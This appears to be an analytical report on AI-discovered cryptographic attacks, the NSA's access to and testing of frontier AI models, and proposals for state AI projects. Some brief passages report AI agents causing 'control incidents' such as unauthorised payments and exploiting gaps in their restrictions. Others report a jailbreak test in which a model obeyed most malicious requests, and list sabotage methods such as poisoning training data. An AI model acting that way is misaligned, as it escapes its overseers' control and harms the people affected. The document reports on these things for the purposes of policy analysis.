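ML-KEM and ML-DSA fit the first row. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), concluded that the new attack needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks" against the two standards, and those earlier attacks are already far beyond practical reach. CIRG is a panel of 21 cryptographers, mostly from universities, who serve in a personal capacity. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the group estimated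 that the new attack would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. A far smaller quantum computer could break existing public-key systems such as RSA, so the group recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

CIRG is not entirely disinterested, since one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards. But an outside review for the security company Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

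Experts differ more about what comes next. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon, and said the important question was whether they would reduce the resources the attack needs at the sizes people use. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the group, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worried that the attack pointed to a weakness that technology would eventually be able to exploit. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considers the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms.

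The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how effective known techniques are. Such links matter because if breaking a cipher would also solve a hard problem, the cipher is at least as hard to break as that problem is to solve. Anthropic also reported finding no faster attack on unstructured lattices, and none on structured lattices for ordinary computers. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, although the strength of such evidence depends on how much effort went into the search. The group asked NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key cipher, even less efficient ones. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two ciphers based on different mathematics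 so that an attacker has to break both.

### The NSA's warning

Two days later the NSA told the operators of US military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. In a joint statement, the NSA, the office of the White House's cyber director and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

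The two statements are compatible. An attack might be too expensive to use on everybody but affordable for a government with one important target. Or it might not work yet but be likely to improve while today's secrets still need protecting. The NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Its warning was for people whose secrets may have to last for decades, and the joint statement was reassurance for everyone else. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the warning a strategic call to arms and not a tactical emergency.

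A different discovery, not the lattice papers, prompted the warning, according to a US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report. The official declined to name the companies that had reported the discovery.

Most of the clues point to elliptic curves. Many secure connections and messaging apps agree on keys through a version of Williamson's key exchange that uses points on a curve. To break it, an eavesdropper has to find the hidden power. On P-256, a common 256-bit curve, the best established attack takes about 2^128 steps. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relayed an NBC News report, based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI and Anthropic had found flaws that sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break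 P-256 and another curve, Curve25519. The source said RSA was unaffected. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

More followed in the next two days. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blogger's timeline, records that Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, had heard from a source he trusted that P-256 was "broken". Schneier warned that cryptographers use the word for any attack that is faster than it should be, even an impractical one. On 3 December Google's Chrome team said that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the organisations that vouch for websites. Google would hardly make such a disruptive change because of rumours alone, and it may know more than it has published. Still, two unnamed sources and a browser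 update aren't enough to judge how strong the attack is.

Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak-language news item, describes a late-October preprint by researchers in Bochum, Germany. They claim that an ordinary computer can solve the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve with b-bit numbers in about 2^(c × b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps, for some constant c. Nobody has given c a value for the 256-bit curve P-256, so the formula alone doesn't show whether the attack threatens it. If c were 1 and the log in the formula had base 2, the attack would take about 2^152 steps, more than the 2^128 that existing attacks need. If c were one half, it would take about 2^76, which would be alarming. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it builds on AI-found results that others are still checking.

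### Who decides what to publish

IBM's researchers kept differential cryptanalysis secret at the NSA's request. Anthropic, by contrast, chose which outsiders saw its results and when to publish. It shared the HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June and published it in July. It sent drafts of the lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published the results two weeks later. The US government was one of several readers who saw advance copies.

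Rumours still spread in those two weeks. *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and three days later an Anthropic engineer shared a link to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement but did not say about what. People feared that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the drafts, complained in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) that Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reported that Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne had told the Science Media Centre there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long". But reviewers needed time to confirm that the attack was harmless, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond*, thought the commentators should have waited.

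The discovery behind the December warning looks more like the DES case. A few companies and an intelligence agency know about an attack and are keeping the details from its possible victims. Unlike with DES, the government has announced that something exists and told people what to install. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly backed the advice. None of the companies or agencies has said whether the government asked for secrecy or the companies chose it.

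Companies may also decide not to look for attacks. In late November *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. These included lattice problems and factoring, whose difficulty protects RSA. One company can avoid a discovery this way, but rivals in other countries can still make it.

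Secrecy at the companies makes it as hard for the public to judge a cipher as secrecy at the agencies did. Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, asked AI companies to give academics access to their best models and to publish unsuccessful attacks too. Anthropic's lattice release included some failures, but only in summary. If a company spent a million dollars on computing to attack P-256 and found nothing, users would benefit from knowing that, but at present only the company would know.

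### Whether the NSA already knew

The blogger Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the companies found something the agency already had. His evidence is a change the NSA made to its list of algorithms for secret information:

- In 2015 it dropped P-256 and required the larger curve P-384, while accepting RSA keys that are only about as strong as P-256.
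- It told suppliers that had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. It gave progress in quantum computing as the reason, although quantum computers threaten RSA as well.
- In December 2026 it recommended the strongest algorithms on the 2015 list as a stopgap. Wang asks how it could be so sure that a brand-new attack would not soon reach P-384.

Wang goes too far in calling a secret weakness "the only explanation" for the advice to suppliers. The NSA said in 2015 that older RSA systems would last longer than it had planned, and it may have wanted suppliers to replace their equipment only once, with post-quantum algorithms. In December the companies could have told the agency how the computation their attack needs grows with the size of the curve. The agency had also already approved the list for this purpose. Kobeissi pointed out that P-256 had been missing from the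 NSA's list for a decade, so its absence in December is weak evidence of a new break.

An older suspicion about P-256 has weakened. The NSA supplied the random-looking number used to generate the curve and never explained where it came from, which worried people just as the unexplained S-boxes of DES had. TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026), an AI-written summary of a podcast, reports that Claude took under half an hour to trace such numbers to an ordinary random-number program of the 1990s. If that holds up, the NSA is less likely to have chosen a weak curve on purpose. The finding has no bearing on whether the NSA later found an attack that works on all curves of that size.

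None of this meets the test that showed the agencies' earlier leads, because the 2015 change makes sense even if the NSA knew of no attack. The NSA's silence before December does not suggest ignorance either, since it was just as silent about differential cryptanalysis. Its choice of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for government secrets is modest evidence that it knew of no practical attack on them. But it could have known Anthropic's lattice result for years and still chosen them, because the attack is useless at the sizes the government uses.

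The NSA still has one advantage, which is that it can combine what the companies report, and what it learns by testing their models, with its own results, which it doesn't have to share. But it depends on the companies for part of that knowledge. In 1974 IBM's small team needed the NSA's help to judge its own cipher, while in 2026 Anthropic sent its results to academics as well as to the government, and the academics published their assessment first.

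## What do security agencies know and control in advanced AI today?

The NSA heard about the December discovery because AI companies told the government. There is no public sign that any security agency has built a general AI model to rival the companies' best, so agencies have to get models from the companies to test or use them. An executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a leading role in testing these models. Within weeks, some NSA analysts lost access to one of the most capable models because of a dispute between its maker and the Commerce Department.

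### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The part on testing, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three steps:

1. Several agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, write a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
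3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's first release to outside partners, which can be much earlier than its general release. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* instead described them as the period before general release. If a company planned to give a model to some banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 2 August, three months before the public's.

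No company has to do any of this. A developer can decline to ask whether its model is covered, refuse access, or release the model regardless of what officials think of it. The last paragraph of the section rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence or approval. But the government keeps its powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

The order's threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. As worded, it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

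In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. It warned that a dangerous model could be missed if a major developer did not take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive model details could become a target. The NSA has reason to worry about this because it lost its own hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers.

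### A framework the public can't read

The White House had until 1 August to turn the third step into a working arrangement with companies. It showed the result to invited firms on 4 August and, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), does not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it only from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

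Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't define those terms clearly. It limits which employees can use a model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several agencies review the models. Companies were told to submit models close to their finished form, and those with less advanced systems will probably not be involved.

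The framework does not cover open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This weakens it as a way to control dangerous capabilities, but the NSA loses little access because it can download the models too.

Companies in the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so by September they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models were covered. One source said the government expected companies to recognise a frontier model when they made one. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's results on "institutional faith".

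If the framework works as these accounts suggest, the NSA's director makes the final decision on a label, but the companies decide whether the label is ever used.

### What the NSA wants and what it uses

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models". He didn't say which models the agency used or whether any company had handed over an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting permission to try the model against classified networks.

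These arrangements differ a good deal in who controls the model. A company that runs the service can change the model, limit its use or switch it off. An agency with its own copy could probably keep using it if relations with the company broke down, until newer models made it out of date.

According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Defense One, the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally in August. Its staff were using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and assessing how well it found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency was therefore using the same model for both of its traditional jobs, protecting American systems and getting into foreign ones.

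The NSA also wants AI to help analysts read what it collects. David Imbordino, who heads the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in September that volume had "always been a problem". According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, he hoped AI would let analysts evaluate scattered information much faster than the days or weeks it takes now. During SHAMROCK, analysts' time limited what the agency could learn from its copies of telegrams. If AI can reliably do the first reading, the agency could learn more from the same intercepts without access to new cables or further codebreaking.

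The NSA is reorganising partly for this purpose. It planned to create new "mission centers", including one for AI, starting in October 2026 and reaching full capacity in January 2027, according to an unnamed source cited by Nextgov/FCW and reported in ExecutiveBiz (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June had told the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

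### How the NSA lost Mythos 5, and got it back

Anthropic released two versions of a new model in June. Fable 5 had safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 lacked them, and Anthropic thought the hacking risk was too great to release it publicly.

Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models because officials feared that users could get round the safeguards. It used export controls, the kind of law that once restricted encryption software. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everybody.

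Some NSA analysts also lost access to Mythos 5, although they were not foreigners. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The *New York Times* also reported the loss. A US official told the defence editor of *The Economist* that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks with permission, had lost Mythos too. Those teams had access through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for selected security organisations.

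It is unclear how much the agency had to lose. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official who spoke to *The Economist* said Warner had misunderstood a description of a red-team exercise. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a red team might well have got into many systems quickly. But red teams often start with some knowledge of the network or a foothold inside it, so even if Warner's version is right, it doesn't show that a foreign hacker with Mythos could have done the same.

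The dispute was short. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that about 100 American organisations had approval and that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off on wider release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By August, Defense One was describing the NSA's loss of access as temporary and the restrictions that caused it as over.

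The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was also still in a dispute with Anthropic. It had labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to relax its limits on some military uses, and Anthropic sued. Punto Informatico's *Nuovi chip AI per la NSA e accordo con Anthropic?* reports that a California court blocked part of the government's action, while an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label.

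Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, an Italian account of *New York Times* reporting, says that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, made an exception for the NSA and let it go on using an advanced Anthropic model. Officials said the two sides were finalising a classified contract that would stop the NSA using the model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted similar terms with other AI companies. Unlike the telegraph companies that took part in SHAMROCK, Anthropic could write a limit into its contract.

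When the NSA bought a Cray computer, nobody else could turn it off. But in June 2026, some of the agency's staff lost access to one of its best tools because a different department acted against the supplier for its own reasons.

### The civilian testers

Two civilian bodies do much of the government testing that the public knows about.

The American testing body is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and took its present form under Trump. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the center is now officially CAISSI. Its agreements with developers cover testing before and after a model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed up in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind,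 Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026 and was out within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, on instructions from administration officials.

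In one evaluation that it did publish, from September 2025, CAISI compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The test needed no secret information, and other researchers could have run a similar one.

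Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Mythos on a simulated attack against a company's network, which takes 32 steps from first entry to full control. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of how Mythos would perform against a well-guarded target.

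Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, but it has been close to GCHQ from the start. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. This arrangement gave the institute's testers access to secret expertise without putting a spy agency in charge of them.

### Commerce, the spy agencies and the Super Intelligence Force

In May 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, disagreed over who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* described White House plans that seemed to favour the intelligence agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for those agencies not to get early access to models useful for hacking, but wanted Commerce involved too.

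The order mostly followed the plan. The lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST, and other officials on the design of the test and the framework. But nobody from Commerce is among the officials the order names for the NSA's director to consult when deciding on a particular model. The argument continued after the order. In June, Gizmodo relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models.

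The two sides can work together, however. On 16 October CAISI, CISA and the NSA's AI security centre published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act without instructions. They introduced the term "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explained that in such an incident the AI system itself causes the trouble, for example by making an unauthorised payment, unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system. Developers should assume that agents will often find and use any gap in their restrictions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that the advice drew partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models.

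By then the president had set up a body above both, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other three leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four came from Commerce. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* described the appointment as giving the intelligence agencies a prominent role in the administration's AI strategy.

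The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches and other failures early, and the president's science advisers will write a report on AI's risks. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the charter proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches.

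So far the Force has relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December some of its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose and pay the auditors.

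### Money, chips and people

The American agencies have large budgets but spend little of the money on advanced chips, which AI needs most. The White House approved a confidential request for $9 billion to buy chips for the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Key4biz. Congress would still have to agree. Another $800 million was already available for urgent computing, according to Punto Informatico.

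| Who | What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Everything it does in a year | $10 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Everything it does in a year | about $80 million |
| US intelligence agencies | Urgent computing, already available | $800 million |
| OpenAI | Computing in 2024, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | about $7 billion |
| US intelligence agencies | AI chips, requested | $9 billion |
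| Alphabet, Google's parent | Capital spending in 2025, mostly on data centres and their equipment | about $91 billion |

These amounts aren't strictly comparable, because Alphabet's data centres also serve search, video and cloud customers, and the agencies' $9 billion would be a single purchase for several organisations. The gaps are still wide enough to make the comparison useful. At OpenAI's 2024 rate, CAISI's annual budget would have paid for about half a day of computing. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies have spent far more since.

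Epoch AI estimated that about $5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 spending went on research and training, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models. The agencies, by contrast, want chips mainly to run models that companies have already trained. Secret networks can't connect to the public internet, so the agencies need separate data centres with their own power supply and liquid cooling. According to Key4biz, the shortage has limited their ability to test or use the newest versions of models such as ChatGPT on those networks. Even if Congress paid at once, Amazon and other suppliers would need a long time to build the sites.

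The shortage is also the best public evidence that the NSA has no secret model as good as the companies' best. A mathematician can discover an attack on a cipher with a blackboard and keep it secret, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips from very few suppliers, and an agency that had them would have little trouble running ChatGPT. The NSA could still have smaller secret models trained on intercepted material, which would need far less computing power and might be very good at one task.

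Comparing staff is harder, because nobody outside the NSA knows how many of its employees now work on AI, or how many could train a frontier model. In the 1950s the agency was almost the only employer of codebreakers, but it can't hold that position in AI, because people with equivalent skill can choose among several rich companies and publish some of their work.

### What the agencies have that the companies lack

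The agencies hold things the companies need. The NSA may know from intercepted communications which hackers a foreign government employs, what they are after and which tools they use. Companies can't legally gather this information themselves. The agency also has real military networks to test models on, and a stock of software flaws unknown to the public. A test built on these flaws would have the advantage that developers could not have trained their models on the answers, even by accident. It is secret whether the NSA's classified test uses them.

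Knowledge of weapons is a clearer case. American law makes nuclear weapon designs secret no matter who works them out, so a company can't just write its own test of what its models know about them. Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads. Government specialists tested its models, and Anthropic and the agency then built a filter to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter had sorted 96 percent of its test conversations correctly. The specialists came from the weapons laboratories, not the NSA.

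The companies have intelligence of their own, however, because they can see how people use their models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. An agency might have detected the break-ins from the victims' side, but only Anthropic had the instructions the attackers gave Claude.

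The same exchange took place over the cryptographic discoveries behind the December warning. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office assessed the danger with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies could contribute their knowledge of which systems used the ciphers and who might be collecting the traffic, while the companies had the attacks and the models that found them.

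American allies depend on the companies at least as much. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* listed NATO and the French, German and Polish cyber agencies among the users of its security models. It reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). Poland's cyber emergency team used the models to help find six flaws in a widely used router system, which the manufacturer then fixed. OpenAI was describing its own product and had an incentive to choose successes, but the Polish team checked its findings on real equipment. The team still had to rely on an American company for the model.

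## Could a security agency gain the same standing in AI?

The NSA's lead in cryptography came from conditions that mostly do not exist in AI, where companies employ the experts and own the computers. A security agency might still gain standing in AI, because governments can order tests, restrict sales and hold secrets that companies lack. But the NSA had its standing in the 1970s because it knew more about ciphers than anyone else in the government, and an agency's standing in AI might depend very little on superior expertise.

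### Testing the old conditions

The table compares American cryptography before about 1970 with AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Cryptography | AI | Does it favour an agency now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the experts | Almost only the government | Mostly a few rich companies | No |
| Who pays for the machines | The government, often as the only customer | Companies, which far outspend the agencies | No |
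| Who holds the data | Agencies held the intercepted messages | Companies hold web text and users' conversations, and states hold secrets | Partly |
| Which way research flows | From open journals to the agencies | Companies also read the journals and hold back their own work | Less than before |
| What a breakthrough takes | A few people with an idea | Ideas and very large computers | Only for narrow uses |
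| Whether an agency can hide its lead | Yes, if it only reads messages | Yes when it uses a model, hardly when it builds a large one | Partly |

An agency would struggle to outbid the companies for AI researchers, but it wouldn't need many of them. In *IV. The Project*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a government AI project with a core team of a few hundred researchers. A government could afford to hire or contract that many people. Clearing them for secret work would be harder because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out, a large fraction of the top researchers are Chinese nationals.

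Funding depends more on will than on means. At its peak, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 0.4 percent of American GDP. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, puts the same share today at about $100 billion a year, which the United States could afford. But Alphabet alone made about $91 billion of capital investments in 2025, so a programme on that scale would roughly match the investment of one large company. The $9 billion that the intelligence agencies want for chips is less than a tenth of what such a programme would cost.

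The state's position on data is better. In August 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, reported that American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material. It warned that China was gathering business, industrial and physical-world data that web crawlers can't reach and that is useful for training robots and self-driving cars. This account comes from a Reuters story relayed by 观察者网, a Chinese news site hostile to the commission, in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). If the commission is right, a state that can order factories and hospitals to hand over their records might gain an advantage in some kinds of AI.

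American agencies hold a different kind of data. The NSA has intercepts, though nobody outside the agency knows whether they would improve a general model. The Energy Department has fifty years of research, which Anthropic proposed to make available to Claude as part of the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. Under that arrangement, the state would supply the data and the company would supply the model, and both would gain knowledge.

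The NSA used to read the universities' work and withhold its own, so research flowed mainly towards the agencies. AI companies now do the same, and an agency that reads every journal still misses what the best developers keep to themselves. That helps explain why, as Defense One reported, the NSA's deputy director said in August that he wanted access to all the models.

Chinese developers, however, let anyone download many of their models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said these models perform near the frontier. The NSA could run one, but it would be relying on a model that a rival country had designed, and the committee warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect how such models differ.

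James Ellis thought of public-key encryption in bed, and about ten people at IBM found and defended against differential cryptanalysis. A small team can also have a good idea about AI, such as a training method that needs less computing, but testing it at full scale means training a very large model, which few organisations can do. Applying an existing model to a narrower task costs less. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme, for example, took about $100,000 of computing. An agency with a copy of a strong model could therefore gain a lead in codebreaking without leading in AI.

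A security agency could also keep its lead secret. If a model helps analysts read foreign messages, the senders don't see it happen. Building a frontier model in secret would be harder, because it needs a huge data centre with its own power supply, and Hendrycks and colleagues noted that satellites would easily spot one.

### Building models for the state

The best-known American proposal for state-backed AI came in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans in every area of thought. It asked for two specific steps:

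- Congress would let the government sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would provide the money.
- The Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but they gave no specific investment strategy, as Tong noted for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. A freelance journalist argued in The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

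Despite the comparison with the atomic bomb, the two steps would make the government a very large customer. The companies' staff would still do the work and learn from it. The state would gain a lead only if the contracts made the results secret and gave officials a share in them. DES is a precedent for that, as IBM's staff found an attack and the NSA had them lock the details in safes.

Aschenbrenner's essay was a forecast more than a proposal. He expected the government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies changed opinion in Washington. He thought the companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, rather than have soldiers take over their laboratories. The government would then work with them much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed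 Martin.

Aschenbrenner argued that companies could not manage alone. They could not protect their models from Chinese intelligence without help from American intelligence, and their chief executives should not personally command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. If AI began to improve itself very fast, somebody would have to decide within days whether to delay a training run, based on ambiguous safety tests and reports about rivals. He compared this to fighting a war, for which ordinary regulation is too slow. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent either. He is also an AI investor, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

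As of December 2026, his forecast is partly right. He expected Washington to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027, and in 2026 the government ordered classified tests, restricted a model and set up the Super Intelligence Force. But the companies remain separate competitors, their safety accord with the White House is voluntary, and Congress has spent far less than the trillions he expected. His deadline has not passed, so the rest of the forecast could still come true.

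*Superintelligence Strategy* is the most detailed argument against a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies companies with training data. They argued that a project with the stated aim of dominating the world through AI would frighten China into stopping it. They listed the means in rising order of severity:

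1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders tamper with the training data or the finished model, or hackers quietly spoil the training so that the model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side can wreck the other's project, so neither dares to try for a monopoly. A government might bury its data centre, but they estimated that construction would then take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would also be very difficult to expand later, and insiders could still sabotage it.

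This is a good argument against an announced bid for supremacy, which is what the commission's talk of "racing to and acquiring" AGI sounded like. It is weaker against a modest project to give the NSA a strong model of its own. It also gives little reason to leave AI to companies. The paper describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, and a rival state would have the same reason to sabotage one that came close to dominance.

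The debate shifted in 2025 and 2026. The commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, cover China's use of data and its bid to control AI from chips to finished models. The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a national project. A press report compared it to the Manhattan Project, but CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* gives its budget as $1 billion, half of it from Japan. That is about one percent of what a peak year of the Manhattan Project would cost today.

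Some people still want a larger role for government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely on the current path, according to a *Fortune* article relayed by SoylentNews. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), saying that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous weapon. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he opposed bailing out the owners. His aim is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's, because one of his complaints is that AI is becoming embedded in the security agencies.

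Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. *AI wars*, a Hindustan Times column, predicted that Washington might insist on monopolising the strongest models, but said it was unclear whether the government had a better answer to the safety risks than the companies did.

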